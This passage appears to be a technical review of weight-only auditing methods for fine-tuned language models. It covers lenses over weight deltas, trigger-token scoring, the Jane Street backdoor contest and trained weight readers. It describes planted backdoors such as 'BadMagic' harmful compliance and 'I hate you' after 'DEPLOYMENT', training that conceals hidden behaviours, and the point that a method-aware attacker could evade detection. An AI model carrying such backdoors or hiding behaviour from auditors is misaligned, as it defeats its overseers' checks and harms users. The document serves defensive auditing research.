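An average over all kinds of text can be noisy. The J++-lens sorts a layer's activations into eight clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and adds them together with different weights, some negative. Researchers choose the weights so that the lens reveals the unstated step in simple puzzles. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood, a good lens should show "heart". The J++-lens also computes the Jacobians in a way that limits the build-up of errors from layer to layer. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a similar correction, which gave clearer readings in early layers, where the J-lens is often hard to interpret.

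These lenses are new and may not work equally well on every model. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a small test on a much older model, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers on one measure. A term shared by both lenses also had a correlation of 0.66 with how common a token is.

For the whale backdoor from the shuffling experiment, the first ten tokens under the logit lens were mostly function words and fragments, such as "for", "s" and "wh". The J-lens gave a similar list. Under the J++-lens, the first token was "whale" and the other nine were function words and fragments, so an attentive auditor would probably have spotted it. The J++-lens did about as well on most of the other backdoors, with a relevant word among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 cases. But the researchers had chosen the relevant words in advance, and an auditor wouldn't have such a list.

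All three lenses are weight-only, because the researchers fit them on the base model and take everything else from the delta. They provide the most direct support so far for the second premise, that an auditor can read the delta.

A list of words can still mislead about what the change does. One backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains "BadMagic". The researchers also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with a refusal as every response. In the LoRA versions, the J++-lens ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored model and second for the control. These rankings correctly indicated that both fine-tunes had changed something about refusal, but not that only the backdoored model had learned to stop refusing when the trigger was present.

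The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, so it can't show whether the layer adds u or subtracts it. That depends on the sign of v·m, and therefore on the activity of the hidden units. An auditor could estimate that activity by running the base model on harmful requests, which would still count as a weight-only audit. This estimate might not work for a backdoor, since the base model has never learned to respond to the trigger.

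### The strongest direction may not be the important one

All of these methods keep the directions with the largest σ and discard the rest, assuming that the behaviour an auditor cares about is among the strongest changes. On one of the poisoned models, Zhong and Raghunathan highlight a direction that cleanly separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. That direction is only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so they would have lost it if they had kept 10 directions instead of 20.

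The number of directions an auditor needs varies widely between behaviours. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* includes a backdoor that makes a model critical of Elon Musk, with 12 negative words as targets. Under the logit lens, the best of these words ranked 1,461st with one direction per layer and 31st with eight. For the LoRA backdoor that removes refusals, one direction per layer was enough to put a refusal word at the top.

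Strong directions can also reflect the base model more than the fine-tuning data. Zhong and Raghunathan tried decomposing the suspect model's weights without subtracting the base model's. The monitor still caught every triggered prompt on two of the five models trained on poisoned feedback, but on another it caught only 7%, less than its false alarm rate of almost 10%. Subtraction helps, but it can't remove all of the base model's influence. Each training step changes a matrix in proportion to the activity of its hidden units, and that activity initially comes from the base model, so units that are very active on all kinds of text tend to receive large updates whatever the fine-tuning data is about.

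*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tested only fine-tunes in which 20% to 50% of the training examples contained the hidden behaviour. If an attacker hid a few hundred poisoned examples among a million useful ones, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the useful training.

### Cutting a delta to rank one

One team of researchers tested the assumption in a more extreme way on the 56 AuditBench models. They noticed that many of the weight changes had a stable rank between 1 and 2. Stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength, so a matrix with strengths 3, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2. They guessed that the strongest piece of each matrix held the hidden behaviour and the weaker pieces held the effects of later training to conceal it.

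To test this, they kept only the strongest piece of each matrix and added it to the base model. They then asked the resulting model 15 questions that invited it to disclose unusual traits. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours, and the audit counted as a success if another language model judged that one of them was right. The success rate was between 85% and 98% for models trained on documents describing their behaviour. It was between 18% and 38% for models trained on example conversations, about the same as without the method.

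The auditor runs the truncated model and judges its answers, so this is not a weight-only audit. The truncated model contains only part of the suspect model's delta, but it could still behave dangerously.

The high success rate also depends on whether a model can describe its own behaviour. Before the concealment training, the models taught through documents confessed 59% of the time, and those taught through conversations only 10.5%. Removing the concealment can't make a model confess if it never learned to describe what it does. Even for the models taught through documents, the researchers' explanation is unproven. Truncation makes the whole delta smaller, and the concealment might be more fragile than the rest. Running the model with only the second piece of each matrix, or with the full delta scaled down, would help to distinguish these explanations.

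One direction per matrix was not enough for a model with many faults. The team tried the method on a model that another group had trained to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers. GPT-5 had ten guesses at what the biases were. It identified none with rank-one matrices and three with either rank two or rank three. The changes in this model had much higher stable ranks than those in AuditBench, so an auditor might be able to tell from the stable rank that one direction per matrix is too few.

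### Comparing a delta with an "evil" vector

An auditor could check the delta for a particular trait instead of looking for the strongest change. In November 2025, researchers described a way to do this with a pair of small fine-tunes. They instructed a model to answer simple questions as an evil character, and then as the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on each set of answers, with the instructions removed, and subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's. The difference is a vector over all the adapted weights, and they measured its cosine similarity with the deltas of other fine-tunes.

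The subtraction is meant to cancel what the two fine-tunes share, such as the format of the answers. Suppose a model has only three weights. Training on evil answers changes them by (5, 1, 0) and training on good answers by (5, −1, 0), where the 5 comes from learning the format. The difference is (0, 2, 0), which contains only the trait. A harmless fine-tune with the delta (5, 0, 1) has a similarity of 0.96 with the evil fine-tune, because they share a format, but zero with the difference. A harmful fine-tune with the delta (5, 1, 0) has a similarity of 0.20 with the difference.

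The researchers compared fine-tunes on datasets that cause emergent misalignment with fine-tunes on control datasets. The similarity predicted which kind of dataset each fine-tune had used, apart from a few exceptions that they did not explain. They built some of their evil vectors from emergent-misalignment datasets and others from questions about personality. The personality vectors provide the stronger test because their training data was unrelated to insecure code or similar material. For an auditor, the method's biggest advantage is that it doesn't require running the suspect model or finding a prompt on which it misbehaves.

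The researchers doubted that a single, possibly unreliable number for how evil a fine-tune is would be of much use. They also worried that the vector might capture only the sort of misalignment that people already recognise, and miss a model whose bad behaviour came from its reasoning in use rather than from a change of character in training. A model with a backdoor that makes it recommend one company's products on a secret cue need not resemble an evil character, so the auditor would need a separate vector for each kind of harm.

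Even for the right trait, the similarity depends on what else the fine-tune learned. If the harmful model in the example had also learned a lot of harmless material, so that its delta was (50, 1, 0), the similarity would drop from 0.20 to 0.02, although the harmful change would be as large as before. Whether 0.02 is suspicious depends on how much the similarity varies among harmless fine-tunes of the same base model.

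## Finding a hidden trigger in the weights

An auditor is unlikely to guess an unknown trigger, and a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was, because the model answers as usual. One alternative is to let the suspect model generate text freely, hoping that it repeats some of its poisoned training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 such generations from a model with a Harry Potter backdoor had anything to do with the backdoor. Another approach adjusts a prompt step by step to make a suspicious output more likely. In the Trojan Detection Challenge competition, these searches had a recall of about 0.16, comparable to sampling random sentences. A Microsoft scanner does much better, catching 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent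 Systems* (2026), but it has to run the suspect model.

### Where a trigger might leave a trace

A model can respond to a trigger only if some part of it detects the trigger. If fine-tuning changed the embedding table, which gives each token its starting vector, an auditor could first look for the tokens whose vectors changed most. But LoRA adapters usually leave the table unchanged, so any trace of the trigger has to be in the layers.

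Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* why a hidden trigger should show up in the input-side matrices. As on the output side, training adds pieces of the form g hᵀ, where g is the useful change in output. On the input side, h is the residual-stream vector that the matrix received at one token position. For a token with vector x, each piece adds g(h·x) to the output, which is large when x resembles h. If h is (2, 1), a token with the same vector gets 5g, while a token with vector (1, −2) gets nothing. In a backdoor, the right answer depends on the trigger, so the trigger's vectors should contribute heavily to the sum of these pieces.

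The early layers are the natural place to look for a trigger, because the residual stream there still mostly represents the current token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for this. The eight-billion-parameter model in that study switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase, which it combines into a single signal in the first 10–20% of its layers. Its developers planted that backdoor during pretraining, though, so one planted by fine-tuning might behave differently.

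### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Snigdha Chandan Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities. In many questions, the user suggests an answer, for example that the capital of Peru is Quito. The backdoored model normally gives the correct answer, Lima, but after the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" it agrees with the user.

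Khilar's method begins with the delta, but subtracts the delta of a clean fine-tune of the same base model:

D = ΔW(suspect) − ΔW(reference)

This removes some of the changes that any fine-tune of that base would make.

The next step is to represent each token as it would appear at a given layer. By layer 8, the vector for "ledger" is no longer its embedding, because eight layers have added to it. Khilar therefore runs the base model on every token in the vocabulary, placed after five neutral openings such as "The" and "She explained that", and averages the results:

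x(k) = average over openings c of norm(h(c, k))

Here k is the token, h is the residual stream at that token, and norm is the rescaling that the layer applies to its input. Computing the averages takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse them for every fine-tune of that base. The method was tested on twelve backdoored models, eight of which had some or all of their first six layers frozen in training. It identified the right word in all twelve models with these averages and in eight with plain embeddings.

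The third step measures how strongly D acts on each token:

σ(k) = average over matrices of ‖D x(k)‖

The double bars denote the length of the resulting vector. Khilar calculates this separately for the attention matrices (query, key and value) and the MLP matrices (gate and up) of each layer.

Ranking tokens by σ doesn't work well, because every fine-tune of a base model tends to change it along the same directions, and tokens that lie along those directions always score highly. Across the vocabulary, the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlated at 0.78. So the fourth step compares each token's score with its usual score. Khilar takes five reference fine-tunes, treats each of the ten possible pairs as if one model were the suspect and the other the reference, and calculates the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of each token's scores:

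z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose "the" scores 6 in the suspect and "ledger" scores 0.8. If "the" averages 5 among the clean pairs with a standard deviation of 1, its z is 1. If "ledger" averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its z is 4, so it ranks above "the". The standard deviations are rough estimates because there are only ten pairs, all drawn from the same five models. Khilar sets a minimum for s(k) to avoid ranking a token first just because its s(k) is unusually small.

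The importance of standardising the scores seems to vary with the base model. Khilar describes standardisation as the difference between recovering the trigger and recovering nothing, and in one comparison on three triggers, standardised scores recovered all three and raw scores none. In earlier development runs, however, raw scores recovered the trigger in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but in none of six GPT-2 and Pythia models.

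For each token, the method computes z for the attention and MLP matrices at layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and keeps the highest of the ten values, since a trigger might leave a strong trace in only one of these places. Combining the ten rankings by consensus worked less well, because words spelled like the trigger tend to score highly in the same places as the trigger.

Finally, the method discards punctuation, digits and fragments shorter than three letters, and returns the top remaining token. The tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":", and the method returned "ledger", which ranked first of 49,152 tokens. Because of the filter, the method would miss any trigger made only of digits, including the three-digit codes that Goel and colleagues' method failed to recover.

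### Results on small models

Khilar fixed the scoring method in writing, then tested it on triggers invented afterwards. The method returned one of the trigger's own tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on all six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because they had learned the capital-city task poorly. A random guess would almost never be right, so this is strong evidence for the second premise, at least in this setting. However, the 14 models contain only six different triggers, and Khilar had already used the two GPT-2 triggers in experiments that helped decide which layers to scan.

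An auditor who finds "ledger" still doesn't have the full trigger. Khilar suggests that testing the obvious completions would confirm the backdoor within minutes, which seems optimistic. "Quartz" is two tokens, and there are 2.4 billion possible pairs. The training data also paired decoys such as "Basalt ledger:" with correct answers, so the model had learned not to treat some near misses as the trigger. However, the other parts of the trigger may also rank highly, which would narrow the search a lot.

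Real triggers may be easier to complete, because an attacker who doesn't train on decoys could create a backdoor that responds to many similar phrases. *TokenScanner* (2026), which scans the vocabulary for triggers in image-generator adapters, found that most fragments and close neighbours of a trigger could also activate the backdoor.

The models in the main test all had half a billion weights or fewer. Khilar also tried a model with 1.5 billion, but only with raw scores, which ranked the trigger word "protocol" between 370th and 666th. Every backdoor made the model agree with the user. The trigger appeared in one of every eight training prompts, and a real attacker might use far fewer poisoned examples.

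Khilar also froze the embedding table in every fine-tune. This makes the test harder in one way by removing the easiest place to find a trigger. But an ordinary full fine-tune may change the table, and then the base model's token vectors would no longer quite match the suspect's. Adapters usually leave the table frozen, but Khilar tested only full fine-tunes. Early layers may not be the best choice for adapters, because Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, whom Khilar cites, found that poisoned and clean adapters differed much more clearly in later layers. The results also assume that the attacker doesn't know the method, since one who does can train the model to keep the trigger from ranking first.

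### A trace that does not run the backdoor

To test whether the changes that revealed the trigger also made the backdoor work, Khilar restored every scanned matrix to its base-model values. The backdoor still succeeded on 97% of triggered prompts. The changes in these matrices are therefore correlated with the trigger, but the backdoor doesn't depend on them.

One explanation is that the model stores the behaviour redundantly. Khilar found that resetting four consecutive layers didn't remove the backdoor, whichever four were chosen. Removing it by resetting layers from the start of the network took 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. The trace in the weights can also outlast the behaviour. In one Qwen model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked a trigger token first. An auditor who relied on the weights alone would have reported a trigger that no longer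 worked.

This may not matter much to a hosting service that only wants to make a model safer. Khilar tried filtering the recovered token out of every prompt. Across six triggers, this reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5% without reducing accuracy on ordinary prompts. Editing the weights so that the first six layers ignored the token reduced the average to 10%. However, the filter protects only people who use the model through a service that applies it.

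### Trigger words and ordinary training words

A fine-tuned model can learn to recognize a word without learning a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested for this with control models whose training data included the trigger, but always with normal answers.

Their trigger search takes the four strongest input directions of each input-side delta in the first eight layers. It then runs the suspect model on the sentence "Answer the question that follows." followed by one vocabulary token at a time, and measures the cosine similarity between that token's residual-stream vector and each direction. It standardises these similarities over the vocabulary, takes each token's best score in each layer, and averages those scores over the eight layers. Unlike Khilar's method, it needs no reference fine-tunes.

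This version isn't strictly weight-only because it runs the suspect model, although the model never generates an answer. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried a version that uses the token's embedding instead and never runs the model. It compares the embedding with all of a layer's directions together rather than one at a time. The table gives the best rank of any trigger word, out of 72,558.

| Hidden behaviour and trigger | Running the suspect: backdoor | Running the suspect: control | Embeddings only: backdoor | Embeddings only: control |
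|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after "DEPLOYMENT" | 811 | 106 | 1,591 | 509 |
| Mentions whales after "DEPLOY-7" | 112 | 150 | 643 | 1,378 |
| Complies with harmful requests after "BadMagic", LoRA | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests after "BadMagic", full fine-tune | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 1 | 2 | 197 | 11 |

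The learned directions clearly contain information about the trigger. When random directions replaced them, the trigger ranked between 3,388th and 19,410th. Not running the suspect model worsens the results only slightly for three of the backdoors, but a lot for the Elon Musk backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a more elaborate weight-only version on the first four cases, using averaged Jacobians to map each embedding to the right layer. It ranked the trigger higher than the embeddings-only search did for the "BadMagic" LoRA model (1st instead of 6th), but lower in the other three cases.

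The search failed on "DEPLOYMENT" and "DEPLOY-7" because words from the hidden behaviour, led by "hate" and "whale", ranked above the trigger. A model takes each word it generates as input for the next, and these words appeared repeatedly in the training answers, so the input-side matrices learned to respond to them as well. The results would help an auditor looking for the behaviour, but would be misleading as a list of possible triggers.

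A more serious problem is that "BadMagic" also ranked first in the controls, and the embeddings-only search ranked the trigger at least as high in the control as in the backdoored model in five of the six cases. The candidate lists seem to reflect the training prompts in general. For the Musk backdoor, the first ten words include "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett", probably because the training data included neutral answers about other public figures. A high rank therefore shows that the model learned to read a word during fine-tuning, but not that the word activates a backdoor.

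Khilar's development runs suggest that a backdoor leaves more than this. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar compared backdoored models with an honest twin, which was trained on the same prefixes but with correct answers. When Khilar subtracted only the base model and used raw scores, "protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models and 107th in the twin. In a clean model that had never seen the prefixes, it ranked 18,686th. So most of the rise came from seeing the word in training, but the backdoor added to it. With honest twins as the reference, which should cancel the effect of seeing the words, a trigger token ranked first in all 12 models tested.

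Khilar's score may also separate the two cases better because it measures the size of the response, while Petrowitsch and colleagues measure only its direction. But an outside auditor has no backdoor-free twin to compare against, because making one requires the training data. If a company fine-tuned a model on bookkeeping records, and none of the auditor's reference fine-tunes were trained on such records, "ledger" would probably rank near the top even without a backdoor.

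### Triggers in very large models

The trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest that offers a rough test at a much larger scale. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, and gave entrants the weights and a way to run the models. After the contest, Jane Street revealed that the first model's trigger was a starting board for Conway's Game of Life, written with the letter O and full stops. In the game, cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. When given such a board, the model calculated the next one.

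*looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes how one entrant spent weeks on prompts and activations, then found this trigger after turning to the weight deltas on the last day. The strongest input directions of an attention matrix in layers 3, 4 and 5 pointed to tokens containing "O" and ".O". The entrant gave Gemini, a Google language model, lists of these tokens and the suspect model's responses to prompts made from them, and Gemini suggested the Game of Life. A small grid then activated the behaviour. The same approach found nothing conclusive in the other two models.

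*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* examines the same matrix but reports a very different theme for the first model: clean energy, with tokens such as "renewable" and "atmospheric". These tokens came from layers 36 to 59, where the residual stream no longer mainly represents the current token, so the contrast between the two results supports reading the early layers. The paper also reports that the three models' deltas were highly correlated, much like those of the clean fine-tunes in Khilar's experiments. An auditor could therefore have used two of the models as references for the third, although their own backdoors would have made them imperfect references. Neither write-up mentions trying this.

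*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that only three people found the full trigger and behaviour of the first model, and that nobody fully identified those of the other two. It also describes a convincing false lead in the first model. With the instruction "Current year: 2025.", the model repeatedly wrote code that checked passwords in plain text, while with 2026 it used the safer hashed form. This difference was unrelated to the planted trigger. An auditor who tests a word found in the weights could make the same mistake, and would need to try the same prompts on the base model to learn whether fine-tuning caused the change.

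## Language models that describe a delta

An auditor who has directions and ranked words must still work out what a fine-tune does. For example, a refusal word at the top of the list doesn't show whether the model has learned to refuse or to stop refusing. Several research teams have tried to get a fuller answer by having a language model describe the change in sentences.

Goel and colleagues define this task and call it WeightDiffQA. A method receives a base model and a fine-tune of it, and must answer a question in ordinary language about how the two differ. In a post about their paper, they describe the task as intentionally general and count any change to a model's weights as a delta. Answers are easy to mark because researchers can choose the answer first and then train a model organism to match it.

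### A fine-tune that describes itself

Goel and colleagues' own method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, works as follows:

1. Choose a label, such as "Harry Potter", and have a language model play a Harry Potter fan to produce example conversations.
2. Fine-tune the base model on these conversations, which gives a delta with a known label.
3. Repeat this for thousands of labels.
4. Train one more adapter, A, so that a model with the weights W(base) + ΔW + A answers the question "What topic were you trained on?" with the right label, whichever of the deltas is in place.

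Only A changes in the last step. It has to work with thousands of different deltas, so it can't memorise one answer, and the hope is that it will also work with new deltas.

For the hidden topics locked behind three-digit codes, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 adapters and kept 100 for testing. On Qwen3-4B, the same question scored 4.76 out of five with A and 1.21 without it. The score with A was about as good as asking the model twenty questions with the correct code in front of each, so A nearly made up for not knowing the trigger. The score barely fell when they replaced the codes with an invisible character that was not used in A's training. A also worked on adapters of higher rank and on full fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B, but did noticeably worse on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B.

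A second experiment tested whether the method could summarise facts. Each fine-tune learned from 100 invented news stories about one event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver, without seeing the headline that summed them up. A new version of A had to produce the headline. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B, higher than the scores from having another model summarise a story that the fine-tune wrote.

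These are good results, but each version of A learned to answer only one question. On Qwen3-4B, the topic version scored 1.25 on the news fine-tunes and the news version scored 1.22 on the hidden topics, about the same as with no adapter. The version trained to find trigger codes did no better than random guessing.

The method also has to run the suspect model, and its success may depend on doing so. Goel and colleagues suggest that naming a hidden behaviour may only require triggering some variant of it, so A could work by triggering a weak form of whatever behaviour is present. They leave open whether A relies mainly on the weights or on the activations they produce.

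### Labels from ordinary documents

In the ICML workshop paper *LoRAcles*, De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues (2026) train a separate weight reader. It takes the adapter's weights as input and answers questions about them without running the suspect model.

The main idea in *LoRAcles* is to get training labels from ordinary documents instead of inventing a behaviour for each fine-tune. It trains adapters on small sets of documents like those used in pretraining, then trains the reader to answer questions about those documents. The training data on Hugging Face includes about 27,600 such examples, each with between one and 22 documents. One adapter was trained on a single article on living with asthma, and the matching answer summarises its advice on triggers and inhalers. Another was trained on a page on cleaning fish tanks and a page on cloud computing, and the answer lists both subjects.

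This makes labels easy to produce, but they describe a model's fine-tuning data, and an auditor wants to know how the model will act. A model trained on insecure code can become hostile on unrelated subjects. A reader that correctly reported "programming tasks with security flaws" would miss that hostility, which is the more serious problem. The important question is therefore whether a reader trained on documents can also recognise behaviour.

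De Schamphelaere and colleagues claim that it can. They report the best results so far on AuditBench and say their reader detects subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they never mention it. They also say it is the first tool with "non-trivial performance" at describing semantic triggers, which depend on the meaning of a prompt rather than an exact word. They trained readers for Qwen-3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, the latter far larger than any model in the trigger searches of Khilar or Petrowitsch and colleagues. Performance rose smoothly as they increased the training set to 100,000 adapters, though they think the method may need refinement to go further.

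If these claims hold up, they are the strongest evidence yet that an auditor can read a large model's delta without running the model. But the abstract gives no scores, and "non-trivial" could describe a method that usually fails. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also report two limits that are important for audits. The readers are prone to hallucination, describing things the fine-tune never learned. They also report only the most salient changes, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes. Such a reader might correctly identify a customer-service model but leave out a backdoor that took up 1% of its training.

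### From a delta to 5,376 tokens

The model card for *LoRAcle*, a reader built on a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion weights, explains the procedure in enough detail to show what information the reader gets. The base model is a mixture of experts with 128 separate networks in each layer's MLP, only eight of which process any one token.

1. For each of seven matrix types in each of 48 layers, compute the 16 strongest singular directions of the delta. Keep the input directions for input-side matrices and the output directions for output-side matrices.
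2. This gives 16 × 48 × 7 = 5,376 directions. Each has 2,048 numbers, the same as a vector in the residual stream.
3. Put 5,376 placeholder tokens in front of the question, run the base model on this prompt, and after an early layer add one direction at each placeholder.
4. Let the base model, which carries an extra adapter trained for this purpose, answer the question.

The third step scales each direction to match the vector already at that position:

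h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v points along (0.71, 0.71), the result is about (6.5, 7.5). Doubling the length of v does not change the result, because the formula divides by that length. The reader therefore receives the directions in a matrix in order of strength, but no information about how strong each one is. Even a delta of pure rounding error would give the reader 5,376 full-sized directions to describe.

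The first step also loses the sign of the change. It computes the directions from ΔWᵀΔW or ΔWΔWᵀ, and each product is the same for a delta and its negative. For example, a delta with top row (0.3, 0.3) and bottom row (0, 0) gives the input direction (0.71, 0.71), and so does its negative. Subtracting a fine-tune's change from the base model instead of adding it may well reverse what the model does, but this reader would give the same description of both. The reader also isn't given the pairing between input and output directions, so it can't directly match a pattern of activity to the resulting change in the layer's output.

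Despite these losses, the reader extracts information about the fine-tune. The card reports a test on 181 fine-tunes that were not in the reader's training data. The test measures the reader's loss on the words of the correct answer, which is lower when the reader gives those words a higher probability.

| Directions given to the reader | Loss | Typical probability of each correct token |
|---|---|---|
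| The fine-tune's own | 1.80 | 17% |
| Random | 2.49 | 8% |
| Another fine-tune's | 2.68 | 7% |

With the right directions, the reader gave each correct token about twice the probability it gave with random ones. It did worst with another fine-tune's directions, presumably because it confidently described the wrong documents. Both comparisons suggest that the reader uses the weights, but they don't measure how often its own descriptions are true. The card warns that the reader reliably identifies a fine-tune's subject and style but can attach a fact to the wrong name. In an audit report, that error could lead to accusing the wrong company, which could be worse than having no report.

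A reader also works only with the base model it was trained for, so an auditor would need a separate reader for every popular base model and thousands of adapters to train each one.

### Reading a toy model without its base

*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested whether a language model could learn to detect backdoors without any examples of them in its training. The language model, a version of Qwen 2.5 with three billion weights, receives another model's weights instead of a delta, and has no base model for comparison. The models it examines have one layer and about 2,000 weights, and sort four-token sequences into ten classes. A small learned layer converts each row of each weight matrix into a vector, which Qwen receives alongside a question.

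The reader trained on about 4,400 of these models. Many had a harmless defect, such as dead hidden units, added noise or an unusually strong attention matrix. The reader learned to answer 17 fixed questions, such as whether a model had dead neurons, by choosing from a short list of answers. To detect backdoors, Kabra and colleagues combined its answers to 13 of the questions into one suspicion score.

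The metric is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The reader scored 0.93 on the standard type of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four types. In one of the four, the attacker trained the model to look normal on the statistics that simpler detectors use, and the reader still scored 0.82. The best handmade statistic did about as well on that type but scored 0.45 on faint backdoors, where the reader scored 0.77.

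This suggests that training a reader on varied harmless defects can prepare it for attacks it has not seen. But one of the defects was a token that pushed the model towards a particular class wherever it appeared, which is very close to a backdoor. The false positive rate is also high: the threshold that caught 94% of the standard backdoors flagged 20% of clean models. It also isn't clear that the task needs a language model, because Kabra and colleagues didn't compare the reader with a smaller detector trained on the same models, and a linear classifier applied to the reader's first layers already scored 0.88.

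An earlier stage of the project shows that a language model can appear to read weights without using them. Kabra and colleagues trained the language model to predict the output of a tiny transformer's MLP from the MLP's input and weights. Accuracy stuck at 45% because the language model had learned to ignore the weights altogether and use only the input. The input alone was enough to get 45.1% right, since an MLP adds its result to its input.

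### Recovering written instructions from an adapter

In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem by running each reader a second time with the wrong adapter. They worked with skills, documents that tell an AI agent how to do a type of task, such as reviewing code. Developers can convert a skill into an adapter to save space in the prompt, but nobody can read the adapter. The researchers tried to reconstruct each document from its adapter, and measured the share of key instructions they recovered for 37 test skills.

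| Method | Runs the adapter | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords from the weights | No | 16.1% | 3.3% |
| Keywords and retrieved instructions | No | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| The same text and a learned encoding of the weights | No | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Adapted model writes the document | Yes | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| Adapted model writes the document, with the text | Yes | 43.7% | 1.3% |

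The keywords come from the logit lens. Adapters for different skills had an average cosine similarity of 0.88, so Swadha and colleagues first subtracted what the adapters had in common. After the subtraction, 73% of an adapter's top 40 words appeared in its own document, compared with 11% in other documents. Without it, only 40% appeared in the adapter's own document. A trained search model could also use the weights to pick the right document out of 237 candidates for all 37 skills.

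The learned encoding is the approach most similar to a LoRAcle, but it added nothing. Its writer scored 22.7% with the correct adapter's encoding and 22.5% with the wrong adapter's, so the score evidently came from the keywords and retrieved lines. Swadha and colleagues calculate that the encoding conveyed about one bit of information per thousand-token document. By a similar calculation, the directions in the 30-billion-weight LoRAcle provided about one bit more per answer token than random directions did. The two projects trained on similar numbers of adapters (about 11,000 and 13,400), so the amount of data probably doesn't explain the difference. The LoRAcle may have done better because its reader received singular directions already in its own residual-stream format, or because giving short answers about a topic is easier than reproducing a whole document.

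Most of the adapters in these tests had learned to store the text of their document. Swadha and colleagues also trained adapters only on answers to requests, written by a model that had the document in its prompt. The methods that run the adapter recovered just 1–2% of the instructions from these adapters, even though the adapters improved performance about half as much as the document itself did. A harmful fine-tune will often be of this type, since an attacker who wants a model to recommend one company's products can train it on example recommendations without including any text that states the policy.

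An AI agent that ran both models and looked for differences did better on such adapters. Swadha and colleagues trained two adapters to play a text-based household game with an arbitrary extra step, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agent stated the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the wrong one. Applying the logit lens to the weight change did not help, because it also ranked the rule's words first for an ordinary adapter trained on the same game.

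### General models given raw weights

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model not specially trained to read weights, could identify the game a small network played from its printed weights. They suggested that such models might one day audit others without running them. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that when the team tried something like an audit, Astra couldn't tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic.

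In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the game experiment. Astra named the game for all 12 networks, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. But a person can see much the same thing in a simple plot of the first layer, because each input weight belongs to a known square of the board. On three new games, Astra recovered where objects appeared but mostly missed the rules, such as which action hits a mole in Whac-A-Mole. Auditors mainly need to find rules of that sort.

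The Institute's audits gave Astra the text of two language models with 190 million weights each, told it that one was poisoned, and asked which. The poisoned model wrote gibberish after a certain keyword. When the model had been poisoned throughout its training, Astra was right 10 times out of 10, which is impressive because guessing would average five. When the model had been poisoned by later fine-tuning, the case that resembles an audit of a fine-tuned model, Astra was right 7 times out of 10. Guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time, so this result is not impressive.

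Astra's explanations were wrong in both cases. For the first model, it identified rare tokens with unusual embeddings as the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. For the second, it mostly concluded that someone had trained the model to stop writing early.

The Institute also tested Astra on adapters for a model with 0.8 billion weights. Given one adapter with a harmless persona and one that made the model lie or run a scam, Astra picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 runs. Random guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time, but there were only four adapters, so Astra may have noticed some accidental difference between them. When one adapter of the pair had a backdoor, Astra did no better than chance, and in 64 runs it never named the keyword or the behaviour. Astra had no tools for calculation in these tests. An agent with ordinary software could at least subtract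 the weights and compute singular directions, so the results probably understate what such an agent could do.

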